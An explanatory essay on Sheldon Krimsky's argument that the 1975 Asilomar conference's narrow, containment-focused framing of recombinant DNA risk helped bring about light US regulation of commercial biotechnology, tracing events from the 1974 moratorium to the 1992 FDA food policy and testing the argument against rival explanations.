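# Krimsky's "From Asilomar to Industrial Biotechnology": how the framing of risk shaped regulation

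## From the Asilomar meeting to rules for commercial products, 1973 to 1992

"From Asilomar to Industrial Biotechnology: Risks, Reductionism and Regulation", an article by the American sociologist Sheldon Krimsky in the December 2005 issue of *Science as Culture*, is about how the United States came to regulate genetic engineering. In February 1975 a group of scientists, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide how to resume research with the new techniques. Krimsky argues that the meeting defined the risk narrowly, as a problem of keeping engineered organisms inside the laboratory, and that this definition prepared the way for light regulation of later commercial products. The relevant events run from the first gene-splicing experiments, in 1972 and 1973, to a 1992 federal policy on food from new plant varieties.

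### Gene splicing and the first fears

Recombinant DNA (rDNA) is DNA that a researcher makes by joining pieces from different sources, usually so that a living cell, most often a bacterium, will copy it. A common carrier for the foreign DNA is a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria keep separate from their main chromosome. The researcher cuts both the plasmid and the DNA from another organism with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at particular points. In the test tube, some of the plasmids close up again with a foreign fragment inside. Once back in a bacterium, these plasmids multiply along with the cell. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, puts the foreign part at one gene or less in a cell that already has thousands.

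Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University reported joining DNA in this way in 1972. The next year Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, combined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics and put the hybrid into *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. They then worked with John Morrow, one of Berg's graduate students, to copy frog DNA in the same bacterium. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) emphasizes Morrow's experiment because it suggested that bacteria could be used to make drugs. Another Stanford student, Peter Lobban, had proposed making human hormones in a similar way as early as 1969.

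Alarm about safety began before the experiments succeeded. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, also a student of Berg's, told a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus, into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes cultured human cells look like tumour cells. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object that the host was a bug "that grows in your gut". If the engineered bacteria escaped, they might carry cancer genes into people. Berg postponed that part of the work and never resumed it.

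Laboratory habits of the time gave some grounds for the worry. Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981, describes workers who handled viruses on open tables and sucked up cultures by mouth through cotton-plugged pipettes. Many early rDNA researchers had trained as biochemists. In an interview quoted in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson 2010), the microbiologist Norton Zinder recalled that they did not know the procedures that protect an investigator from infection.

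Peterson counts eleven hazards that scientists were discussing by 1973. One was the "shotgun" experiment, in which a researcher cuts up an organism's entire DNA and clones the fragments without knowing what they do. Another was that if gut bacteria began to make an animal protein, the immune system might attack both the intruder and the body's normal bacteria. *Trust in Science* identifies antibiotic resistance, bacterial toxins and sequences from tumour viruses as the main worries, and a lack of knowledge about how new combinations of DNA would behave as the underlying problem.

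### The moratorium of 1974

Berg helped to organise a meeting at Asilomar in January 1973 on the hazards of tumour viruses rather than rDNA. The risks of rDNA came up in June, at a research conference in New Hampshire where Boyer described the splicing work. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, to study the problem. The academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974.

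In July the committee published a letter asking scientists worldwide to voluntarily defer two kinds of experiment. The first gave antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins to bacteria that had neither. The second linked DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. Scientists could still join animal DNA to plasmids, though the committee wanted them to weigh such experiments carefully. It also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee to write guidelines and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

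The moratorium had no legal force, but Cook-Deegan wrote in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a federal bioethics commission, that he knew of no violations while it lasted.

### Who came to Asilomar, and what they discussed

The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American research, governmental and industrial institutions, 51 from comparable institutions abroad, and 21 from the press. The organisers invited people who were using rDNA or thinking of it, experts on the hazards, and people whom the session chairmen picked. They did not seek official representatives of any agency.

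Fredrickson's list of names shows that nearly all the scientists came from universities and research institutes, with a handful from firms such as General Electric and the drug company G.D. Searle. Four lawyers also attended. Philippe Kourilsky, one of the French participants, later regretted the absence of "ecologists with a global point of view". The reporters could attend only if they filed no stories until the meeting ended.

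The Asilomar programme covered four scientific areas and a fifth on ethical and legal concerns. The organisers left biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda, though neither was obscure. The press had covered human genetic engineering for years, and *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* cites a May 1973 magazine article on how widely laymen and scientists were discussing it. Many countries had agreed in 1972 on a convention banning biological weapons, which came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

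The legal session took place on the third evening. The lawyers told the scientists that the public was paying for the research and would insist on a say in it. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained negligence and strict liability and suggested in passing that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their experiments. According to Fredrickson, this strengthened the scientists' resolve to finish the job themselves. An open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, had circulated that morning. Its signers doubted that molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely on their own and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a part in the decision. The participants did not formally discuss the letter.

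The organisers wrote a provisional statement overnight and put it to the participants on the last morning. Four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. Watson had signed the call for a moratorium but now wanted it lifted without detailed restrictions.

### What the meeting recommended

The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sets out two principles. Containment, meaning the measures that keep engineered organisms from escaping, should be an essential part of the design of every experiment, and its effectiveness "should match, as closely as possible, the estimated risk". Under these principles, most of the work could go ahead.

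To apply the second principle, Berg and colleagues sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk. Joining DNA from bacteria that swap genes in nature needed only minimal precautions. Cloning unidentified fragments of mammalian DNA needed moderate precautions, because such DNA might contain unknown viruses. Berg and colleagues also asked scientists to put off some experiments, including work with toxin genes or with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, and any culture of more than ten litres that could make a harmful product.

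In the statement, Berg and colleagues wrote that serious problems might arise in the longer term from large-scale applications in "industry, medicine, and agriculture". They admitted that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive outdoors and thought it particularly important to find out before anyone attempted such applications. They did not propose who should regulate commercial products.

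NIH had set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in October 1974. The RAC first met the day after the Asilomar meeting ended and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

### Physical and biological containment

The RAC spent the rest of 1975 turning the recommendations into detailed rules. It replaced the four Asilomar categories with four levels of physical containment, which Talbot describes:

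- **P1** is an ordinary microbiology laboratory, such as the one in which a hospital grows samples from its patients. People work on open benches.
- **P2** adds equipment for particular operations. A researcher who runs a blender, which throws fine droplets into the air, does so inside a ventilated safety cabinet.
- **P3** turns the whole room into something like a giant hood, with air that flows inward from the corridor so that microbes do not drift out.
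- **P4** is for the most dangerous work. The researcher handles everything through gloves fixed in the wall of an airtight cabinet, and showers before leaving.

Biological containment was the newer idea, and it took up much of the discussion at Asilomar. It means using an organism that is unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The standard host was K-12, a strain of *E. coli* grown in laboratories since the 1920s. K-12 with approved plasmids or viruses counted as the first level, EK1. For EK2 and EK3, scientists weakened the strain further, for instance by making it depend on a nutrient supplied in the laboratory but scarce in nature. They also had to give NIH data on how well the weakened strain survived. Each type of experiment required a specific combination of physical and biological containment levels.

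### The 1976 Guidelines and the people they bound

NIH released its Guidelines on 23 June 1976, and they appeared in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, on 7 July (NIH 1976). According to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, they set stricter conditions for research than the scientists had recommended at Asilomar. The RAC also drew up a list of prohibited experiments, including deliberate release, which meant intentionally placing an organism containing rDNA in the open environment.

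The Guidelines applied to NIH's own laboratories and to its grantees and contractors. They were a condition of funding, with no statute to back them, and other federal agencies soon attached the same condition to their money. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, writes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that this worked as well as it did in universities because most of the money for rDNA research in the 1970s was federal, and a researcher who broke the rules could lose it.

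Two cases show the sanction in use. Early in 1977 researchers in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that the RAC had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. They destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. *Science* reported the breach that September, which led to Senate hearings, but the official investigations ended in no further action. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put rDNA into two patients abroad without authorisation, violating both the Guidelines and the rules on human subjects. Cook-Deegan reports that he lost several grants and resigned as chair of his department.

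### Congress and the private firms

The Guidelines did not apply to companies that took no federal money. In July 1976, Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy wrote to President Gerald Ford to urge that every part of the research community follow them. Two environmental groups, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Environmental Defense Fund, petitioned for regulations that would be binding on all researchers, including private corporations. Ford set up a committee of the federal agencies concerned, and in 1977 it recommended a new law that would extend the rules to industry.

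Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on rDNA that year. Johnson's (1982) briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, describes some that would have stopped the research until a risk assessment was complete and others that would have licensed laboratories and the people in them. More than a hundred witnesses testified. At a public forum of the National Academy of Sciences in March, protesters sang "We shall not be cloned". By then, according to Cook-Deegan, everyone assumed that a law would pass, and the argument was about what it would contain.

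None of the bills became law. Two, S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House, got through their full committees, but neither reached a floor vote. Congress took no action on S. 2234, a milder bill of January 1980 that would only have required companies and others not covered by the Guidelines to notify the government of their genetic engineering work. A few states and towns, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, made their own rules.

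### Looser rules, and companies that volunteered

While the bills stalled, expert opinion on the hazard shifted. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting rDNA could not make it cause disease. On 22 December 1978, NIH issued revised Guidelines that lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted some classes entirely. The Guidelines also set out a procedure for further changes, which required public notice and an open RAC meeting each time. NIH used this procedure about every three months.

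The RAC changed at the same time. It had begun with 14 scientists and added two laymen in 1976. It now had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

NIH then relaxed the Guidelines quickly. In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment required for many experiments with K-12, the host in about 80 per cent of all studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 altogether. In April 1981 David Baltimore, an Asilomar organiser, and Allan Campbell, who had also attended, proposed turning the remaining rules into a voluntary code without penalties. In February 1982 the RAC voted 17 to 3 to adopt instead a version that kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. That June it declined to add a ban on using rDNA to develop biological weapons, reasoning that the 1972 convention already covered the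 matter. By the middle of the decade almost all experiments were exempt (Olson, *Biotechnology*, 1986).

Commercial interest began before Asilomar. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and Yi notes that Berg knew of the plan while he was organising the meeting. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that an inventor could patent an engineered organism. The case concerned a bacterium developed by Ananda Chakrabarty, who had represented General Electric at Asilomar.

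NIH created a voluntary scheme for such firms, and it became Part VI of the Guidelines in January 1980. A company could register its experiments, ask for advice, and have NIH check the membership of its safety committee. NIH promised to protect trade secrets. Talbot reported that 51 companies had registered their committees by 1983. The 1978 rules required the NIH director's approval for certain experiments above ten litres, and companies that were not obliged to seek it did so for the large-scale manufacture of human insulin, growth hormone and interferon. NIH approved these proposals after RAC review, and in April 1980 it published containment recommendations for large-scale work.

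Walters calls this a "quasi-regulatory role" and says that Fredrickson encouraged the RAC to accept it until other agencies, especially the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), could do the job. Companies also stood to gain, and Fredrickson was later pleased that the RAC had helped prevent delays between the laboratory and the factory.

### The Coordinated Framework of 1986

Physical containment could not work for a crop or for a microbe that a farmer sprays on a field. By the mid-1980s, companies and universities were asking to test such organisms outdoors. Olson mentions federal approval of the first two field tests, one of plants engineered to resist disease and the other of bacteria altered to reduce frost damage on plants sprayed with them.

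On 26 June 1986 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. The office had concluded that existing laws would be mostly adequate, and it divided products among the agencies that already dealt with products of the same kind. The framework created no new agency and asked Congress for no new statute.

| Agency | Products | Main legal basis |
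|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration | Food, food additives, human drugs | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act |
| Department of Agriculture | Plants and microbes that might be plant pests; animal vaccines | Federal Plant Pest Act; Virus-Serum-Toxin Act |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Microbial pesticides; other microbes for uses that no other agency covered | Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act; Toxic Substances Control Act |

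The NIH Guidelines remained in force for federally funded research, but they suited agricultural research poorly. In 1986 they gave no specific containment conditions for research on whole plants and animals, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1994). In December of that year, the Department of Agriculture announced that it would propose its own guidelines, and it brought together scientists from universities, government and industry to work on them.

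The Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee was meant to coordinate five federal agencies, but it had trouble doing so. By the time Fredrickson wrote his history, the Environmental Protection Agency had declared that it would attend no more meetings until the committee was reformed.

### The food policy of 1992

The FDA applied the same approach to food on 29 May 1992 in its "Statement of Policy: Foods Derived from New Plant Varieties". The policy covered all new varieties, whether the breeder had crossed two plants or used rDNA. This is product-based regulation, which is triggered by what a product is or does, rather than process-based regulation, which is triggered by the use of genetic engineering.

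In the policy, the agency interpreted a law it already administered, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Two parts of that law mattered most. One forbids the sale of food containing a harmful substance and makes the seller responsible for checking. The other requires producers to get a food additive approved before selling it, unless qualified experts generally recognise the substance as safe.

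The FDA had to decide whether to treat an inserted gene and its products as food additives. All food from plants and animals contains DNA, so the agency did not expect the gene itself to raise a safety question. It expected most of the resulting proteins, fats and carbohydrates to be the same as substances people already ate, or very similar, and these did not need approval as additives. A substance that differed significantly in structure, function or amount might need approval. Producers made the initial judgement, and the FDA encouraged them to consult it beforehand but did not require it.

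The FDA also did not require a label merely because a food's maker had used genetic engineering. It wanted labels where a change mattered to the person eating the food. In the FDA's example, a tomato containing a peanut protein had to be labeled unless the producer could show that the protein would not cause an allergic reaction.

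## Krimsky's argument in 2005

Sheldon Krimsky had followed these disputes for almost thirty years when he wrote the article. Counterbalance's *Sheldon Krimsky* lists his degrees in physics, his doctorate in philosophy, and his post in urban and environmental policy at Tufts University, near Boston. In 1976 the city council of nearby Cambridge temporarily banned rDNA research and set up a review board, made up mostly of non-scientists, on which Krimsky served. Tufts University's *Publications*, a list of his writings, includes two articles about the board, one of which calls it a "citizen court". He later surveyed the rDNA laws of other towns and states, and in January 1980 he debated David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, in *Nature*.

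Krimsky's main work on the subject is *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), a history of the rDNA controversy. It came out a year after his study of about 1,000 pages, partly about Asilomar, funded by the National Science Foundation. *Biotechnics and Society* (1991) covers the first ten years of the biotechnology industry.

The full text of the 2005 article was not available, so what follows is partly a reconstruction. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes two sentences from the article and many passages from *Genetic Alchemy*. In the first sentence, Krimsky points out that no surveillance programmes checked whether laboratory workers were catching infections from the agents they handled. In the second, he writes that Asilomar "gave the appearance of offering a technical response to problems of risk", and adds that most commentators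 recognise that scientific uncertainties are "too great to avoid the intrusion of values and self-interest".

If the evidence cannot settle how dangerous an experiment is, somebody has to choose how careful to be, and that choice depends partly on what the person values and stands to gain. A rule that looks purely technical hides the fact that somebody made this choice.

### The argument step by step

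The wording and order of these steps are a reconstruction:

1. The scientists at Asilomar defined the risk as the chance that an organism from one of their experiments would escape and do harm.
2. That definition left out what people might later do with the technique, including commercial uses, and gave the public no part in the decision.
3. NIH built its Guidelines on the same definition.
4. The definition suited companies. Once experts agreed that escaped laboratory bacteria were unlikely to hurt anyone, the case for strict controls looked weak, although nobody had settled the questions about commercial use.
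5. The definition of 1975 therefore helped to bring about light regulation of commercial biotechnology.

The first two steps follow *Genetic Alchemy* closely. Krimsky writes there that the participants' aims, so far as they had specific ones, centred on the hazards of experiments they wanted to do. He objects that this focus "takes no cognizance of commercial ventures or other possible non-academic uses". A letter by Paul Berg about the meeting's aims fits this description. Berg wanted to identify the experiments scientists would like to do, work out the risks, and find ways to reduce them so that the work could proceed.

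But the scientists also considered harms other than infection. Krimsky sorted the letters they exchanged before the meeting into eight scenarios, including new plant diseases and disturbed biochemical cycles. Allan Campbell of Stanford considered what might happen if researchers gave nitrogen-fixing genes to species that lacked them. He thought a catastrophe was extremely unlikely, but a few thousand extra cancer deaths seemed less significant to him by comparison.

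Krimsky's claim that the organisers "bracketed" commercial applications also needs some care. He reports that Baltimore told the opening session that human genetic engineering was off the agenda because arguments about values and politics would confuse the technical discussion. The only other subject Baltimore ruled out was military use.

One working group did write about industry. It discussed bacteria that would make insulin in pharmaceutical factories, and warned that their huge numbers would make containment much harder. The group set such uses apart from its ordinary hazard ratings and recommended them only after someone had shown that the bacteria would be harmless even if they escaped. The scientists still treated factories largely as very big laboratories. This supports a narrower version of Krimsky's second step, in which the meeting considered industrial accidents but left aside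 most other questions about industry.

Krimsky's complaint about who took part is easier to establish. Most participants came from fields that would benefit from the research, few came from the health sciences, and nobody represented environmental interests. He suggests that the organisers could have asked professional societies in fields such as infectious disease to nominate people, called openly for papers on the hazards, and invited environmental and occupational health groups. He thinks they did not because they feared "losing control of the issues".

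For the third step, most of the evidence is in the Guidelines themselves. *CRISPR as agent*, a study of the metaphors scientists use for gene editing, calls the four levels of physical containment the most significant outcome of Asilomar. *Genetic Alchemy* helps explain why the rules ended up with NIH: after the lawyers' warning about the Department of Labor, some scientists became more willing to accept modest regulation, provided it came from NIH. The legal session also focused on escape. One of the non-scientists at the meeting, writing in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), recalls that his task was to make the scientists aware of the penalties "if some Frankenstein bug escaped a lab".

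The NIH was a natural choice to set rules for experiments, but it could not bind private firms, so making it the regulator reinforced the focus on the risks of experiments.

The fourth step has the least support in Krimsky's own words. The titles of some of his other works suggest it, such as "The Corporate Capture of Genetic Technologies" (1985), but the mechanism given above is an inference. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that a broader definition in 1975 would have led to stricter rules later. Even if every other step is true, companies might have won light regulation anyway. Berg believes that Congress lost interest in a ban when Genentech first sold shares to the public.

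### Two meanings of reductionism

The word "reductionism" in the article's title could refer to two separate mistakes. The biological mistake is judging an organism by its parts, and the political one is treating a public question as a technical one.

The Guidelines relied on biological reductionism. Researchers determined how much containment an experiment needed by considering the host, the carrier DNA and the source of the inserted gene. This works as long as the parts behave together as they do separately, which is not always the case. *Start of history at the cutting edge*, a book review in Times Higher Education, gives an example from cancer research. Mice without either copy of p53, a gene that suppresses tumours, should develop cancer, but some never do because other genes can take over its function. The reviewer accepts that researchers can ignore such complications in some experiments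 but thinks it dangerous to ignore them when treating patients.

George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, gave Grace two examples closer to rDNA. In one, researchers combined mousepox virus with IL-4, a gene for an immune-system protein. They expected the result to be less harmful than the ordinary virus, but it was more harmful. The other example concerns the weakened, nutrient-dependent *E. coli* strains of the 1970s. Church and his colleagues broke open wild *E. coli* near these strains and found that the strains survived on nutrients from the broken cells. The designers were right that the strains needed nutrients, but they had overlooked nearby bacteria as a source. Wild *E. coli* live in guts and sewers, where an escaped laboratory strain would probably end up.

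The laboratory record is evidence on the other side. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of rDNA experiments without any documented hazard to public health. Judging risk by the parts therefore seems to have given the right answer for *E. coli* K-12 in a laboratory. But this is weak evidence about a soil microbe in a field, because a company would choose a microbe that lives well there.

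Krimsky had used the word "reductionism" in the biological sense before. In 1995 he gave a paper on engineered microbes with the subtitle "From Genetic Reductionism to Ecological Modeling". The same year he and several colleagues published an article on microcosms, small model ecosystems used to test microbes before release. The 2005 title probably uses the word at least partly in this sense.

The sentence about "the appearance of offering a technical response", however, fits the political sense better. Any citizen can have a view on whether companies should sell engineered organisms and who should decide. If officials ask only how long a bacterium survives in a sewer, which is a question for microbiologists, they have also decided that other citizens' opinions don't count.

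Even the microbiologist's question involves values. In *Genetic Alchemy*, Krimsky describes how the leading scientists expected anyone who feared a hypothetical hazard to show that it was plausible. Under the opposite rule, scientists would have to show that their work was safe. No experiment can decide between these rules, because they differ over who should bear the consequences of not knowing.

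Self-interest is harder to prove, but some of the best evidence comes from the scientists themselves. Berg later said he was struck by how often they saw risks in other people's experiments "but not in their own". Robert Pollack, who had objected to Berg's original plan, admitted that he was free to worry because his career did not depend on the technique. In the 2003 article *Science on Trial*, Krimsky makes the general point that most scientists still believe ethical concerns about conflicts of interest do not apply to them.

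The two senses support different steps of the argument. The claim that Asilomar left out commerce and the public depends only on the political sense, and would hold even if the containment rules had been biologically perfect. The biological sense matters for how NIH classified experiments, and especially for any attempt to use good results with K-12 to justify relaxing controls on quite different organisms. The claim that the definition suited companies depends on both senses, because companies gain if regulators infer a product's safety from its parts or treat safety as the only question. Even if the safety record resolves the biological objection, the political objection remains.

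### An illustration: one gene at three scales

The following illustration, which does not come from Krimsky, uses a gene for an enzyme that breaks down cellulose, the tough material in plant cell walls. Scientists discussed such genes before Asilomar. Ananda Chakrabarty of General Electric hoped that *E. coli* with cellulose-digesting genes would let people in hungry countries get calories from plants they could not otherwise digest. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist, replied to him, then changed his mind four days later. He reasoned that if gut bacteria destroyed the roughage in people's food, bowel diseases, including cancer, might become more common.

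A researcher puts the gene into weakened K-12 and grows one litre of it in a flask. The containment approach deals with whether the bacteria can get out, whether they would survive, and whether they could hurt anyone. Those questions are sensible here, and the answers determine the type of room and the strain. The approach misses fairly little, but it sets up barriers without necessarily checking the health of the people behind them. Krimsky identifies this gap in his sentence about surveillance.

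A company grows the same strain in a 10,000-litre fermenter to sell the enzyme. The containment question is the same, but the fermenter holds far more cells. If *N* is the number of cells and *p* is the chance that each cell escapes and survives, the expected number of survivors is *N* × *p*. Suppose each millilitre holds a billion cells and *p* is one in a hundred trillion. The flask contains a trillion cells, so the expected number of survivors is 0.01. The fermenter contains ten thousand times as many cells, so the expected number is 100. Engineers can reduce *p* by improving the seals and killing the cells before discarding the waste.

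The approach is less useful for evaluating the finished product. It does not address how the purified enzyme affects workers who handle it every day, or whether anyone needs the enzyme. It also does not establish who has authority over the company.

Another company puts the gene into a healthy soil bacterium and sprays it on fields after the harvest so that the stubble rots faster. The product works only if the bacterium survives in the open. A regulator who relies on containment can only forbid the release, as NIH did in 1976, or declare the organism harmless. Neither decision helps the regulator work out how long the bacterium will last, whether the gene will move into other microbes, or what will happen to soil that depends on slowly rotting straw. *Trust in Science* points out that bacteria in a suitable environment grow quickly and spread easily, which makes it hard to keep research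 on them separate from use.

More ecological research would not answer other questions, such as who pays if the bacterium damages a neighbour's crop. *Normalizing Novelty*, Levidow and Carr's study of the Environmental Protection Agency, describes a debate about the social and political risks of biotechnology as well as the environmental ones.

Chakrabarty's original idea was more like releasing bacteria in a field than keeping them in a flask, because his bacteria were meant to live in people's intestines. The harm that Curtiss imagined would have come from the bacteria working as intended.

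Biologists were slow to take up these problems, according to *Regal's brief history of biotech risk concerns*. The version published by GMWatch, a partisan group that campaigns against genetically modified crops, says that new worries about deliberate release began to emerge in 1984 and that scientists became reluctant to inform themselves about them. The difficulty remained after the dispute. A meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary led to work on how to govern biotechnologies beyond conventional containment, the subject of *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*.

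### Why the organisers kept the agenda narrow

Berg and Singer (1995), two of the organisers, wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that they had deliberately left the wider implications of genetic engineering out of the meeting. The meeting was short, and they thought it premature to discuss applications that were so speculative and "certainly not imminent". Berg added in 2004 that they had expected others to deal with these issues "as they became imminent and estimable". Maxine Singer had gone further in a 1978 letter, writing that it was foolish to predict when particular advances would come, and therefore too early to make policy for them.

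Baltimore gave Grace a different reason, that the participants knew about the ethical questions but felt unqualified to answer them for the rest of civilisation. He and Berg think the meeting succeeded because it kept to science. They contrast it with later debates on embryonic stem cells, in which people who disagreed about when life begins could not agree on anything else.

This defence has some force. The organisers were unsure they could get agreement even on the narrow agenda. They expected to lose a vote on their statement and at first planned not to hold one. If the programme had also included human genetic engineering and biological weapons, the three-and-a-half-day meeting might have produced nothing, leaving researchers with either no rules or an indefinite moratorium.

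The point about timing is weaker. Berg knew that Stanford was already seeking its patent when the meeting opened. Nobody in 1975 could have known that human insulin from engineered bacteria would enter clinical trials in 1980, but the working group's passage on insulin factories shows that commercial production was already a definite prospect.

In *Genetic Alchemy*, Krimsky leaves room for a narrow meeting. He writes that the scientists could at best supply "one set of the inputs into the policy", and that the biohazards "did not fully represent the problem". On this view, the organisers could reasonably ask specialists about laboratory hazards, but it was a mistake to base the whole policy on the specialists' answer. Government officials and Congress shared responsibility for that mistake.

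He also doubts that the agreement was as complete as it looked. The plasmid group felt that the organisers had overlooked much of its work, and its chairman, Richard Novick, pressed them to publish its report in full. They refused, partly because it might look like a minority report. Baltimore had warned that if the scientists failed to agree, others would decide the issue for them. The plasmid group had also written that the greatest potential hazard from altered microbes was perhaps their military use, a subject that Baltimore had ruled out on the first day.

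Tactics played a part even in a strictly scientific agenda. Baltimore explained that the 1974 committee had taken a softer line on some experiments because the arguments against them were more convoluted and scientists would have been less willing to accept a strong recommendation. That may have been wise, but it means the committee judged both what was dangerous and what its colleagues would tolerate, which is the kind of mixture Krimsky's 2005 sentence describes.

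Berg's view later moved some way towards Krimsky's. His 2008 article in *Nature* portrayed Asilomar as a brilliant success, according to *CRISPR Democracy* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. But in it he also urged publicly funded scientists to work out regulation with the wider public as early as possible. He wrote that once company scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late".

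## How later history tests the argument

Krimsky's argument assumes that a broader agenda at Asilomar would have led to stricter rules for companies. Historians can't test this directly, but they can check what it implies. If it is right, we would expect officials to have relied on the containment definition when they rejected stricter rules, and places that defined the problem more broadly to have ended up with different rules. The assumption would be weaker if places that started from containment adopted strict rules anyway, or if another cause was enough to keep the American rules light.

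### Other explanations for light federal rules

The simplest rival to the framing explanation is that the fears of 1975 turned out to be wrong, but the two don't really compete. The rival explains well why NIH relaxed its laboratory rules as specialists came to agree that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless. But evidence about escaped bacteria could only settle the debate for people who thought it was about escape.

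For crops, the timing is a problem because the White House published the Coordinated Framework in June 1986 and engineered crops first reached farmers in 1995, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Agricultural Biotechnology*, a 2005 article by Gregory Conko and Henry Miller. Two reviews that supporters of the crops often cite, by the National Academy of Sciences in 1987 and the National Research Council in 1989, also came after the framework. Officials did have some expert backing. Issues in Science and Technology's *Give Genetic Engineering Some Breathing Room*, a 2015 article by Drew Kershen and Miller, cites a 1982 analysis by the European office of the World Health Organization, which concluded that existing methods could handle the risks. But for crops this was still a prediction in 1986, because nobody had yet grown them commercially.

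The prediction has held up well so far. Miller (2019), in *Tales of Woe*, quotes a 2016 review by the National Academies that found no sign of higher health risks from engineered foods than from others, and "no conclusive evidence of cause-and-effect relationships" between the crops and environmental problems. Miller goes further and says that nobody has documented a case of harm to health or to an ecosystem. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard people looked for harm, and Levidow and Carr found that American regulators rarely required companies to supply new ecological information. Kershen and Miller count three trillion servings of engineered food in North America, so a large, quick effect on the people eating it would be hard to miss, but researchers could much more easily overlook a slow change in soil or insect life.

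Lobbying is a more serious alternative explanation. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright attributes much of the outcome to pressure from industry and the fear that other countries would get ahead. She calls Congress's failure to regulate private firms a "non-decision" (quoted in Scheffler, *Asilomar Goes Underground*, 2025). Companies with enough at stake might have defeated the 1977 bills no matter how anyone had defined the risk.

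Still, the containment definition gave lobbyists a good argument. Stanford University even defended its patent on the basic technique on safety grounds, claiming that a patent would help control how people used it. Yi finds little evidence of such control in the commercial race to clone insulin that followed. The bills stalled just as expert opinion on the hazard was shifting and the first companies were appearing, so we can't separate the effect of the lobbying from the effect of the argument using the federal record alone.

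The third possible cause is President Ronald Reagan's deregulation policy, which Scheffler, citing the historian Charles Weiner, connects with the loosening of federal rules. Reagan cannot have started the loosening, because the 1977 bills had failed and NIH had relaxed its Guidelines twice by the time he took office in January 1981.

White House policy explains much more about what came later. Levidow and Carr report that officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted a rule covering every genetically modified microbe, but the White House guidelines ruled this out. Further guidelines, which Vice President Dan Quayle influenced, required agencies to identify a specific risk and show that extra oversight was worth more than it cost. The EPA's draft rules stayed blocked until the Clinton administration removed these conditions. A new president could therefore change the rules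 even though the 1975 definition stayed the same.

However, the deregulators did use a narrow definition of risk. Levidow and Carr summarise an argument by Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, that the government kept biotechnology under old statutes to limit the public's influence. Without a new law, opponents had fewer chances to go to court, and the official debate narrowed to physical safety. This is close to what Krimsky describes, except that the decision dates from the 1980s.

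The framing of biotechnology as a question of measurable physical risk may not have come from Asilomar. Jasanoff (2000), in *Between Risk and Precaution*, traces American risk-based regulation to the environmental policy of the 1960s, when courts and legislators stopped waiting for proof of harm. Agencies then developed formal, mostly quantitative methods to estimate the risks of industrial activities. An official in 1986 could have learned this approach from the regulation of chemicals.

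### What companies wanted around Boston

Robin Wolfe Scheffler, a historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested the usual account by shifting the focus away from Washington. He used internal papers of the company Biogen, city records and local newspapers to follow biotechnology firms as they looked for buildings in Greater Boston. These firms matter because commercial work soon made up 95 per cent or more of all use of rDNA.

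In 1976, Cambridge turned the dispute into a matter of public health. Massachusetts law gave towns broad powers against anything that might injure health, so the city could forbid experiments that NIH allowed. Its 1977 ordinance required researchers to follow the NIH Guidelines strictly, banned work at the P4 level and created a city committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees. David Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that research he wanted to do was legal under the NIH rules but illegal in Cambridge.

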